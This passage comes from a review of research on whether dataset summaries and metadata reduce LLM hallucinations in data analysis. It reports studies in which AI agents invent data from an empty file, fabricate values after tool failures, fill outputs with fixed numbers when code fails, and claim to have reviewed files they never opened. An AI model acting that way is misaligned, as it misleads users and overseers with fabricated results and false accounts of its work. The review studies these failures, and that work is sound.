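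A more direct test would count hallucinations in queries written with and without each part of the summary. A program can check whether every table and column exists, and whether each value in an exact-match filter appears in its column. It would flag the charter school query from Domínguez and colleagues because "Y" is not in the data, even if the final count was right. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* comes close to this test with a manual review of 500 ChatGPT errors, but it groups invented tables, columns attached to the wrong table and wrong values into one category. The review also covered only wrong answers, so it could not find hallucinations in queries that were marked correct.

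## Do summaries reduce false numbers and unsupported findings?

Even when a query returns the right result, the model can misreport a number, misdescribe it, or add a conclusion it does not support when explaining the result to the user. Few experiments measure these errors, and hardly any change only the dataset summary. The available results suggest that models report far fewer false numbers when they receive the right figures, but still often draw unsupported conclusions from them.

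### How do researchers calculate a hallucination rate?

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations, or of items that contain one, divided by the number of items checked. The result depends heavily on what counts as an item. Suppose a model writes this report on the invented sales table:

1. The table holds 50,000 sales, and 58% came through the web.
2. The north was the largest region, with 31% of sales.
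3. Buyers gave an average rating of 4.1, so most customers were satisfied.
4. Customers cancelled 6.2% of sales, mainly because delivery was slow.

Each of the four sentences makes two claims. Six of the eight claims are correct, but the second claims in sentences 3 and 4 have no support, because most sales have no rating and the table does not record why customers cancelled.

| Item | With a hallucination | Total | Rate |
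|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Sentence | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Error rates measured per answer also rise with answer length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with *n* claims has a 1 − 0.98^*n* chance of containing at least one error, which is 33% for 20 claims.

Errors tend to cluster, so the share of answers containing errors cannot be reliably converted into the average number of errors per answer. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) checked 40 answers that three AI tools gave about a collection of documents. ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated in 40% of their answers, but Gemini's faulty answers averaged four hallucinations and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5. Across all their answers, that works out to 1.6 hallucinations per answer for Gemini and 0.6 for ChatGPT.

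The rate also depends on which kinds of claims a study counts. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) distinguishes claims that contradict the data, claims that can't be checked against it, and misleading claims. In the sales report, the reason for the cancellations can't be checked and the statement about satisfaction is misleading. A study that counted only contradictions would give this report a rate of zero.

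Automatic checkers are a cheaper way to label claims than using people, but they make mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flagged instances found that 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own errors. Most of the rest involved differences between sources. Counting every flag would have roughly doubled the hallucination count. The three language models that judged reports for *DMAIC-Bench* agreed only moderately with the experts.

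*FAITH* (Zhang, Wang and Fu, 2025) tests models without a judge. It hides values in the annual reports of large US companies, asks models to fill them in, and compares their answers with the original values. This works for numbers, but a conclusion such as "most customers were satisfied" has no original value to check it against.

### Adding metadata to the prompt

The most direct test of describing the data comes from Rumiantsau, Vertsel and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*. They added metadata to the prompt, including the data's source, the period it covered and the variables relevant to the question. They compared this with the unaided model, Grok-2 Beta, and with a fine-tuned model, meaning one with extra training for the task. These are the reported hallucination rates:

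| Type of problem | Unaided | Fine-tuned | With metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative dates | 18.4% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Data summarisation | 6.5% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Generic answers | 20.3% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Unnecessary introductions | 33.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Choice of chart type | 38.3% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

The improvement on relative dates is plausible because a model needs the data's end date to determine which months "last quarter" covers, and the metadata gave the period. The source and dates help much less with summarising data, which requires the model to work out what the data contain.

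However, the figures are weak evidence. The team works for Narrative BI, an analytics company, and used proprietary data that others cannot check. The paper does not give the number of questions in this test or identify who labelled the answers. If there were 100 questions, the improvement in summarisation would be about two answers. The last three rows also cover problems that are not hallucinations in the usual sense, since an unnecessary introduction or a badly chosen chart can be accurate.

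The paper also contains errors. Its formula for the hallucination rate divides the number of outputs by the number of hallucinations, so two hallucinations in 100 outputs would give a rate of 5,000%, although the tables evidently use the correct calculation. More seriously, the three figures for relative dates also appear under "indirect questions" in another table, which tests a semantic layer that translates users' terms into the names and rules of the data. All three figures are unlikely to match by coincidence, so one row is probably a copying mistake. This makes the improvement for relative dates, the largest relevant one, the least certain.

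In a final test, Rumiantsau and colleagues combined metadata and the semantic layer with strict rules, including when not to answer, and also made the model write code first. They reported a hallucination rate of 1.52%, compared with 16.67% for GPT-4o and 13.64% for Grok-2. Every figure in this test is a multiple of 1/66, which suggests that there were 66 questions and that the combined system hallucinated on one, GPT-4o on 11 and Grok-2 on nine. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the combined system used the company's own model, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the four methods together or from the metadata alone.

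### Looking up public statistics

A system can also give the model the figures themselves. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this with DataGemma, a set of Google models connected to Data Commons. Data Commons is Google's collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus.

In the first method, the model drafts an answer and writes a question next to each statistic, and a program looks up the official figure. In an example from Chen and Ramaswami (2024), in *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons*, the draft gives California's population as 39 million, and the program asks Data Commons what it is. When Data Commons returned a figure, the results were:

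| | Smaller model, 366 statistics | Larger model, 114 statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure was correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure was correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both were wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The lookup was far more accurate than the model's memory but still failed about 40% of the time. In most of these failures, Data Commons returned a related statistic instead of the right one. The paper describes showing users both figures, while Chen and Ramaswami describe replacing the model's figure automatically. According to the paper's results, automatic replacement would have swapped a correct figure for a wrong one in about 3% of cases with the smaller model and 7% with the larger one.

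The second method retrieves whole tables, and then a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes the answer. The team tested it on 101 questions, using two models to choose what to look up.

| Claims in the answers | Smaller lookup model | Larger lookup model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that were accurate | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
| Inferences that were correct | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 |
| Inferences that were incorrect | 6.1% | 19.5% |
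| Inferences without support | 22.0% | 4.1% |

Without the tables, Gemini gave only 28 statistics, and 39% of them were correct. With the tables, it copied numbers almost perfectly but got about a quarter of its inferences wrong. One unsupported inference was that a median age of 35 meant a place had many young professionals and families. Similarly, agents in *NumTrace* usually reported the right value but were less reliable about what it measured.

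Evaluators got the 99% figure by comparing each number with the retrieved table, so it measures how accurately Gemini copied the numbers, not whether the table was the right one for the question. Only 24 and 29 of the 101 answers used any statistics from Data Commons, often because Data Commons had no relevant data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their own team did most of the evaluation.

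### Computing the facts before writing

Some systems compute the facts with ordinary software and use the model only to put them into words. Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, in *Analysis Augmented Report Generation*, describe one such system from Northwestern University, called Satyrn:

1. Its developers label the database with readable names, units, links between tables and the kinds of analysis that suit each column. The result is much like an enriched dataset summary, but a program uses it instead of the model.
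2. The user chooses a type of report, such as a ranking, which determines the calculations.
3. The program runs the calculations and inserts each result into a ready-made sentence, such as "Oregon is ranked 4 according to median fire size."
4. The model turns these sentences into a report.

The team generated 200 reports in eight fields, using Satyrn and two alternatives, and labelled all 3,319 claims by hand. When GPT-4 had no data, 47% of its claims were factual, but many were too vague to be useful. With OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 run code on the data files, 58% were factual. Code Interpreter's errors were more often false claims than unsupported ones, because it often failed to run correct queries. Satyrn's share of factual claims was about 30 percentage points higher than Code Interpreter's, even with the small model Mistral-7B.

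The format of the results also mattered. In an ablation, Mistral-7B scored 36 points lower when it received the same results as tables instead of sentences, which brought its score close to those of the two alternatives. Larger models interpreted the tables much better. The tables could have abbreviated column names and lack units, so a small model had to infer what some numbers meant.

The comparison favours Satyrn in some ways. Satyrn's own calculations served as the reference facts, although the team manually checked disagreements. Code Interpreter could not handle the larger files, so it covered only five of the eight fields. Satyrn also ran predefined calculations, whereas Code Interpreter had to work them out from a description. Satyrn can answer a question only if someone has already defined the analysis.

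The model can still change the meaning of a fact when rewriting it. In the paper's example, the program ranks Oregon by median fire size, but the finished report describes this as its rank by "average fire size". A few huge fires can make the average much larger than the median.

*Representing data in words* (2025) also found that models wrote more accurate text from a verbal description of statistics than from the raw numbers. It measured accuracy by having a model recover the description's categories from the text. This test favored the verbal descriptions, because raw numbers do not show where one category ends and the next begins.

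### Checking chart summaries sentence by sentence

In *ChartInsighter*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied written summaries of line charts. They first asked four models to describe 20 charts and found 199 hallucinations in 1,083 sentences. The most common were leaving out important details and getting the direction of a trend wrong, at 22.1% each. Wrong numbers made up only 3.0%, partly because the models seldom included numbers that required calculation.

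The ChartInsighter system divides each line in a chart into sections and computes facts such as the highest and lowest points. Models then describe the trends, compare several versions of the description and revise the text. A final step checks for specific mistakes, such as calling a local peak the overall maximum.

Six people with a background in data visualisation labelled summaries of 75 other charts, sentence by sentence:

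| System | Hallucinations per sentence |
|---|---|
| ChartInsighter | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| VL2NL, an earlier system | 1.63 |

These figures are average counts of hallucinations per sentence, not percentages of sentences, so VL2NL's can exceed 1. The summaries in the full collection averaged about nine sentences. At that length, ChartInsighter would still produce more than one hallucination per summary on average.

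The definition of hallucination is also broad. It includes missing details and "junk descriptions", such as vague or irrelevant statements, which together made up 34% of the hallucinations in the first set of charts. VL2NL scored badly partly because it was not designed to describe trends, and leaving them out counted as an omission. All three systems received the full data table, so ChartInsighter's advantage did not come from having more data. It could have come from the computed facts, the repeated revisions or the final check, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

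### Is it the description or the code?

Many systems both describe the data to the model and run code on the data. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model with neither a description nor code execution, with each alone, and with both. None of the experiments above tested all four conditions.

Rumiantsau and colleagues tested code separately, using GPT-4o instead of Grok-2. When the model had to write code or structured output before answering, the reported hallucination rate fell from 13% to 3.1% on totals and other aggregates, and from 21% to 1.4% on calculated metrics. These improvements are larger than the one for summarisation with metadata, but the models and tasks differed. The baselines also varied widely. On "reasoning" questions, the unaided model's rate was 10.2% in the code test and 48.3% in the semantic-layer test.

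Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) test the effect of running code more cleanly in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. They asked ten models questions about cause and effect, first with the raw data in the prompt and then with the option of running code. GPT-4.1's score rose from 25.2% to 37.3%, but Mistral-7B's fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, and weaker models often wrote code that failed. The ten-model average rose by only about two points. The best score was only 43.0%, because a model can calculate correctly and still choose the wrong analysis or misinterpret it.

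In an experiment at Intel, Bouattour and colleagues isolated the effect of descriptions. Their model always answered by writing a query, and it got more answers right when it had descriptions.

Summaries and code probably prevent different errors. A model can copy a figure from the summary, but it needs code to calculate one that the summary lacks, such as the median sale.

### Findings from newer data agents

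In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a database, brief descriptions of its tables, and tools for running SQL and Python. The models had to choose on their own what to report. In a sample of 1,850 findings, average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next.

These rates are much lower than DataGemma's rate of wrong inferences, but Liu and colleagues counted only correct facts that the model could not have learned from the data it had seen. They did not count false conclusions. For example, models explained changes in a company's finances by naming an acquisition that did not appear in the data. When a query of hospital records returned only part of a patient's medication list, models added drugs that doctors often prescribe for the same condition. In a separate review of 206 failures, the team found that stronger models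 commonly made assumptions that the data did not fully support.

An invalid analysis does not always reach the final report. Experts working on *DMAIC-Bench* examined 32 cases in which an agent continued when it should have stopped. In 17 of them, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or a recommendation for an action that the evidence had ruled out. In the other 15, the agent left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable alternative.

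Agents can also make false claims about their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports from incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the gap. A log of opened files would reveal this, but a dataset summary would not, since it describes the data, not the agent's actions.

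### Why can't a summary explain causes?

People often ask why something happened. For example, one question Rumiantsau and colleagues used was why a company's conversion rate (the share of people who respond to an advert by buying) fell during its last campaign. The data might show when it fell and for which customers, but not why.

A detailed summary can even suggest the wrong cause. Suppose that customers who bought by phone cancelled 12% of their orders, while those who bought online cancelled 5.6%. A model might conclude that ordering by phone causes cancellations and recommend moving customers to the website. Now suppose the sales break down like this:

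| Cancelled orders | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 50 of 1,250 (4%) | 1,044 of 26,100 (4%) |
| Large orders | 250 of 1,250 (20%) | 580 of 2,900 (20%) |
| All orders | 300 of 2,500 (12%) | 1,624 of 29,000 (5.6%) |

For orders of the same size, the cancellation rate is the same in every channel. Phone sales have a higher rate overall only because more of them are large orders, which are cancelled more often. A summary that gave only cancellation rates by channel would be accurate but would not show the effect of order size.

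Adding order size to the summary would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't explain why customers cancel large orders. They might regret spending so much, or large orders might take longer to arrive. If both explanations would produce the same table, they would also produce the same summary, so a model couldn't use the summary to choose between them. The company would need other evidence, such as delivery records, customers' stated reasons or an experiment.

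*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) bases a related argument on the data-processing inequality, a theorem about information. If a model sees a dataset *D* only through a description *S*, its output *Y* cannot contain more information about the dataset than the description does:

I(*D*; *Y*) ≤ I(*D*; *S*)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The same reasoning applies to an unknown cause *C* that the model can learn about only through the data:

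I(*C*; *Y*) ≤ I(*C*; *S*) ≤ I(*C*; *D*)

A summary can therefore omit evidence about a cause, but it cannot add evidence that is missing from the data. A written description can include outside evidence, such as a note that the website was down for a week, but the explanation then depends on that note. A model may also have learned relevant facts in training, like the acquisitions in the study by Liu and colleagues. Its explanation could then be true, but the user couldn't confirm it from the data.

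Meaningful names can make this problem worse. Du and colleagues created data about a drink's effect on health and changed only the drink's brand name. Whatever the data showed, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was good for people when it was called "HealthPlus" and bad for them when it was called "UltraSugar". Claude 3.5 Sonnet always concluded that it was good, even when the data showed harm. These models are old, but the result points to a risk of enrichment. A description that helps a model find the right column can also suggest a conclusion before the model has analysed anything.

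More recent models can recognise when evidence for a cause is weak, but they often leave this out of their answers. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models statistics that could not establish a cause. In one case, companies that used AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted to cut meetings. When asked for an academic assessment, the models identified a specific problem of this kind in 92% to 100% of responses, but when asked for management advice based on the same statistics, they did so in only 7% to 18%.

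How often the models responded cautiously depended heavily on the exact request. Of the 35 cautious responses to requests for advice, 34 came from the one scenario that asked how the company should judge the evidence. The other five scenarios asked for help with a proposal or plan, and only one of their 200 responses was cautious. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, scored all the responses. Okumura checked 50 of these scores, all for Opus 4.7's own responses to requests for advice, and agreed with 90% of them.

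The models had the same facts in both conditions, so they did not leave out the warning for lack of data. A single follow-up asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the share of cautious responses to between 73% and 100%. A similar reminder in a dataset summary might help, but Okumura tested it only after the model had given its advice.

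## What happens when the data are missing or the summary is wrong?

Most of the experiments so far gave the model enough data to answer the question. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests what agents do when the data cannot support an answer. It has 33 research tasks that an agent can finish only by misrepresenting something, so the right response is to report the problem and stop. In one task, the agent is told to analyze sensor readings from industrial machines and recommend maintenance, but the file has nine column names and no rows.

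Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a report whose contents did not come from the file, and the report did not mention that the data were synthetic. The report stated that a table of 2,400 rows and nine columns had been loaded. It gave a vibration level of 3.50 millimetres per second, a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and a speed of 1,487 revolutions per minute. It also named four machines, compared them with an international vibration standard and included a maintenance schedule.

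### How often did agents invent data?

The team tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM-5 and Kimi 2.5. Each ran in the same simple agent setup, which let it read files, run code and write a report. The agent could also quit, although the instructions described quitting as a "project failure".

According to the paper, every model generated synthetic data when it received an empty dataset, but the team's repeat runs contradict this for GPT-5.2. The team ran the three tasks about missing data three times per model under each of two versions of the instructions. GPT-5.2 did not generate synthetic data in any of its 18 runs, while the other six models usually did.

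One version of the instructions put pressure on the agent to finish. It banned asking questions and "giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". The other version left those rules out. The table gives the number of runs, out of 21, in which agents generated synthetic data, and the number in which they did not disclose it:

| What the file contained | With pressure: synthetic | Undisclosed | Without pressure: synthetic | Undisclosed |
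|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sensors: column names only | 18 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Ocean measurements: many blank cells | 18 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Electricity demand: one week, for a yearly forecast | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the pressure made agents much more open about synthetic data but hardly changed how often they produced it. Agents rarely invented electricity data, probably because they had a week of real data, though a week is a poor basis for a yearly forecast.

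Disclosing a limitation does not make such a report safe to use. Yang, Liu and Xu found that agents often mentioned a limitation in one section but left the tables and recommendations unchanged. If a maintenance schedule lists machines that do not exist, a manager who reads only the schedule would still send engineers to service them.

Three tasks are too few to estimate how common this is in ordinary work. The researchers also labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well they agreed with one another.

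### Can a schema make invented data more convincing?

The sensor task listed the file's columns, including "vibration_rms_mm_s", "bearing_temp_c" and "rpm". From those names, a model can infer what each column measures, its units and roughly what values would look normal. The invented table then has the right columns and sensible numbers, so a reader who compares it with the real schema will find nothing wrong.

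A schema may therefore make an agent less likely to invent columns, while making any dataset it does invent more plausible. A profile could make the invented data even more convincing, since it supplies realistic ranges and averages. This is an inference from one task, and the experiment did not test it. A direct test would give agents the same empty file in three versions, with real column names, meaningless names, and no names. Helwig used these three conditions when he asked models to describe columns.

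A profile of this file would also have included the line "0 rows", which might have stopped some agents. But the agents could have counted the rows themselves, so missing information was not the whole problem.

### Errors that look like successful results

Data can also go missing during an analysis, when a database or web service fails to return what the agent asked for. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with questions about fictional company records, such as an account's balance. The model had to call a tool, which always either reported an error or returned the status "ok" with a useless result.

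The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of dishonest answers across four sets of instructions, with 86 questions for each type of failure, or 172 in the first row:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% to 1.2% |
| "ok", with the reply cut off before the value | 3.5% to 10.5% |
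| "ok", with no data | 4.7% to 8.1% |
| "ok", without the needed field | 4.7% to 14.0% |
| "ok", with old information or an unavailable value | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| "ok", with unreadable characters | 16.3% to 24.4% |
| "ok", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2% to 46.5% |

The model almost always reported a failure honestly when the tool explicitly signaled it. It did worst when the reply looked successful but contained something else in place of the value.

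These rates include more than invented numbers. A reply that the balance is "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, although few users would mistake it for a figure. So does a refusal that gives a false reason, such as a privacy policy that does not exist. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the answers, and the team checked only 30 of its labels by hand.

### Incomplete data

Partial results may be the most dangerous case for data analysis. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, then made one of the tools fail. In one task, the tool returned half of the rows the agent needed to add up revenue, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

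Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. For faults that returned partial data, the rate was 38.3%. To check that the content of the reply caused the difference, the team made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned:

| What the agent received | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
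| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents could often find the data another way, so many answers were correct even after a denial. Partial data made them less likely to look for another source. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

"Fabricated" has a broader meaning here than in the sensor example. The agent that reported $32,000 had added up real rows correctly but wrongly presented the result as the total for the whole table.

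The studies seem to disagree about explicit errors. These led to almost no dishonesty in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, but to a 16.0% fabrication rate in the one by Kaynar and colleagues. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value that no other tool could supply, while Kaynar and colleagues set tasks with several steps and other routes to the answer, which left more ways to go wrong. The models also differed, and about half of the fabrications after a denial came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a denial, but did so in 25% of its runs with partial data.

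### Invented results after the code fails

Even with complete data, an agent may report a result for a calculation it could not finish. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data science problems, describes final reports with specific accuracy scores and settings that no executed code had produced. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the calculations in physics papers. In several tasks, the agent's simulation failed and the agent filled the output files with fixed values or fitted curves, although the instructions prohibited this.

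Neither benchmark reports how often this happens, and such cases can be hard to confirm. In one evaluation printed in *DSAEval*, the model acting as judge wrote that an agent had reported error figures its code did not produce, then wrote in the next sentence that the code had calculated them correctly.

### Out-of-date summaries

A profile describes the data as they were when the profiler ran. Suppose the company in the sales example starts recording refunds in January 2026 and gives them the status 2. The old summary still lists 1 and 0 as the only values in that column. If a model selects completed sales by excluding status 0, it will now count refunds as revenue. The list of values was complete when the profiler made it, so nothing in the summary looks wrong.

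In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) measured the effect of old data, though not of old profiles. They simulated a company's software licence records as staff left, prices changed and contracts renewed. An agent answered 180 questions from a stored copy of the records. The researchers counted an answer as a freshness error if it was wrong when the question was asked but had been right when the system last updated the underlying data.

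When the agent used a copy first made 28 days earlier, it made 45 freshness errors if the system never updated the copy and four if the system updated it on a schedule. The updates made no difference when the copy was one day old. The system scheduled updates by how fast each kind of record changed: daily for licence assignments, weekly for prices and monthly for contract terms.

A similar schedule would make sense for dataset summaries. Row counts and latest dates may change every day, while the meaning of a column may stay the same for years. An old summary should usually do less harm than old data, because the model's query still runs on the current table. The risk is greatest when the model copies a figure from the summary or relies on an old list of codes.

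A schema change can go unnoticed when a company stops updating a column but leaves it in the table, because queries that use the column still run and return old values. If the column were deleted, those queries would fail with an error. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) includes questions where this can happen in a test of analytics agents. Lee's system checks each query against a current list of columns and rejects any query that uses a retired one.

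### Unrepresentative samples

Some systems show a model the first rows of a table, or compute a profile from them. In a table sorted by date, those rows can differ greatly from the rest. The sales table has 50,000 rows covering 731 days, or about 68 sales a day. If sales are spread evenly, a profile of the first 1,000 rows would cover only the first half of January 2024, and a model given that profile might tell a user that the table has no sales from 2025.

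A random sample avoids this bias but can still miss rare values. If a value appears in a share *p* of the rows, the chance that a random sample of *n* rows misses it is approximately:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A random sample of 1,000 rows has more than a one in three chance of missing a code that appears in one row in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/*p* rows, where *p* is the fraction of rows containing the code, or 3,000 rows in this case. Extreme values are harder to capture, since a random sample of 1,000 rows has only a 2% chance of including the largest sale in a table of 50,000 rows.

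A profiler can avoid some of these problems by computing the row count, minimum and maximum from the full table and sampling only for slower statistics. It can also label the sampled figures, for example as "values in a sample of 1,000 rows: 1, 0", so that a model does not treat a partial list as complete.

### False descriptions

A false description can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose someone swaps the two codes in the sales summary, so that it lists 1 as cancelled and 0 as completed. A model asked for the number of completed sales would then count about 3,100 instead of 46,900. Automatic checks would not catch the error, because the query would use a real column and a real value. Without any description, the model might have looked for other evidence or mentioned that it was guessing.

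Such mistakes are plausible, since Wretblad and colleagues found that between 4% and 22% of the model-written descriptions they checked were incorrect. People make them too. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, found that some of the benchmark's column descriptions were unclear, misleading or insufficient. An agent could lose points because of these flaws.

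It is less clear how often models notice that a description is false. *Beyond Static Rules* (2026) presents a method that rewrites the descriptions of three to five columns at a time, using synonyms, new sentence structures or other languages. Because the rewrites keep the original meaning, they test whether a system is sensitive to wording. A test of false descriptions would have to change the meaning, for example by swapping two codes or replacing "cents" with "dollars", and count how often the model checked the description against the data.

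A correct description does not help if the model ignores it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent had to weight each map square by how much of it was land. It had a description of the data, and its script found the variable for each square's area, but the script left out the land weighting. The result was within a few per cent of the right answer and looked convincing on a chart.

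The same group reviewed 28 incidents from agents it had run on climate data. In one, an agent lost access to the output of a detailed climate model and used a different version instead. It recorded the change in its log, but the combined result no longer meant the same thing. In another, the agents subtracted past weather data from a model's projections and treated the whole difference as climate change, although part of it came from the model's bias. Both datasets were correct and well documented, but the description would also have needed to include which comparisons were valid.

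### When the data contradict what a model expects

A model may also rely on what it learned in training over the data it is given. According to a review in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), larger models often do this when a text contradicts their stored knowledge, depending partly on how coherent and reliable the text seems. But in ClashEval, a 2024 experiment cited by Sethi and colleagues, altered documents led models to abandon correct knowledge.

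Both findings concern written text. The closest evidence for datasets is the experiment by Du and colleagues, in which two models' conclusions about a drink's effect on health depended more on its brand name than on the data.

Famous datasets are an extreme case. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt et al., 2024) showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word. GPT-4 could consistently write out all of the Wine dataset and all of Iris, a table of measurements of 150 flowers that has appeared in textbooks and tutorials for decades.

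Newer research has found similar behaviour, though it varies greatly between models. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) tested whether models could complete rows of Iris from memory. One Qwen model completed 182 of 250 correctly, while a small Llama model completed five. No model could reproduce Adult or Titanic, two other very common datasets, but the paper's own method still found signs that models had learned about them.

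*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* used a different test, which removed every row of one category from a dataset, showed the model the remaining rows and asked it to label the removed ones. An ordinary prediction method scores zero because it has never seen the missing label. The language model recovered the labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and mostly for Wine and a set of bank records. General knowledge, such as the fact that tumours are either benign or malignant, may explain part of this. Either way, the answers relied on information that was not in the prompt.

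A model may be able to identify a dataset from its schema or a few rows. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o could supply the column names of a well-known heart disease dataset and write realistic rows for it. If an analyst has corrected, filtered or extended a famous table, the model might report figures from the original. The user would have trouble noticing the error because those figures would be accurate for the original table.

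Memorization can also distort experiments on grounding. A model that has memorized a public dataset may do well with a poor summary, or with none, and then do much worse on a company's private tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* describes research in which performance on memorized datasets fell to nearly random when meaningful column names and categories were removed or scrambled.

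### Which additions might help?

Three lines could cover several of these problems in the sales summary:

```
computed on 5 January 2026 from all 50,000 rows
covers sales from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025
not recorded: reasons for cancelling, refunds, product names
```

The evidence for such additions is mostly indirect, because the experiments changed what tools returned or how the whole system worked, and not the summary alone:

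| Addition | Problem it could reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | An empty file, or a query that read only half the table | Not tested for these problems |
| Dates covered | A question about a period outside the data | Tested only as part of a larger system |
| Complete list of values | A filter on a value that does not exist | Tested only as part of a larger system |
| Statement that data are unavailable | Missing data that look like a valid result | Reduced fabrication when a tool returned it |
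| Date of the profile | Old codes and figures | Regular updates to the data helped; a date alone is untested |
| Known defects and valid comparisons | Correct data used for the wrong purpose | Proposed but untested |

A stored row count looks especially useful for partial data. Kaynar and colleagues built a second agent to supervise the first, and it lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial data. The supervisor acted only after an error appeared, and a partial result contains no error. Checking the answer against the rows the tool had returned did not help either, because the total matched those rows. With a stored row count, a program could detect that the agent had read only half of the table.

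However, Wang and colleagues found that adding row counts to MCI-SQL's summaries slightly lowered accuracy on intact data. A system could avoid this loss by keeping the count out of the prompt and having a program compare it with the number of rows read.

Lee tested coverage dates and lists of values as part of QueryProof, a system that uses fixed rules to decide whether to answer a question. It declines if the requested period lies outside the data, if a filter value is missing from a complete list, or if no column matches the concept. QueryProof answered 37 of 80 test questions. None of its 24 answers to answerable questions was wrong, but the other 13 were to questions it should have declined or asked the user to clarify. Its false success rate was therefore 35%, compared with 75% for a larger model given only a direct prompt.

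The comparison does not show how much the coverage dates contributed, because Lee did not remove the rules one at a time and the larger model had none of the definitions or checks. QueryProof also declined many questions it could have answered. Before the final test, Lee found that five phrases in the system's word list must have come from the test questions. Lee deleted them, but other design choices may still reflect knowledge of the test.

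Instructions can help when a model has some sign that data are missing. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% on partial data. An agent that has not detected the missing rows has no basis for applying the instruction.

A more specific instruction worked much better in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues. Before answering, the model had to write a line stating whether it had retrieved a usable value, either "OK" or "FAILED". The instruction listed examples of failure, including empty results and redacted values. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 (14.1%) to 6 of 688 (0.9%). But every tool call in this test failed, so the result does not show how often the model would write "FAILED" when the data were fine. The test also did not include an incomplete table that looked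 complete.

Kuznetsov and colleagues propose attaching to each dataset a machine-readable record of its known defects, valid uses and loading instructions. Such information is rare. In a survey they cite of 4,041 papers describing datasets, only 8% stated limits on how far the data generalise. In their river basin example, the agent had the information but did not use it, which suggests that some of these facts should also be built into automatic checks. When the same models could use only validated tools, the share of tasks they solved on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%, though there were only seven tasks.

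## Is a summary still needed when the model can query the data?

Preparing a summary might be wasted effort if a data agent can look up whatever it needs. Every figure in a profile comes from a query, and an agent can run queries itself. Zhou and colleagues' survey of data agents reports that early systems put a schema or a table in the prompt, while newer ones inspect the data as they work.

### Exploring the sales table

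Suppose someone asks how much completed web sales brought in. The summary of the sales table has no total for that combination, so the model has to run a query in any case. An agent without the summary might work like this:

| Step | Result | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| List the columns | Eight names and types | "amount", "status" and "channel" look relevant |
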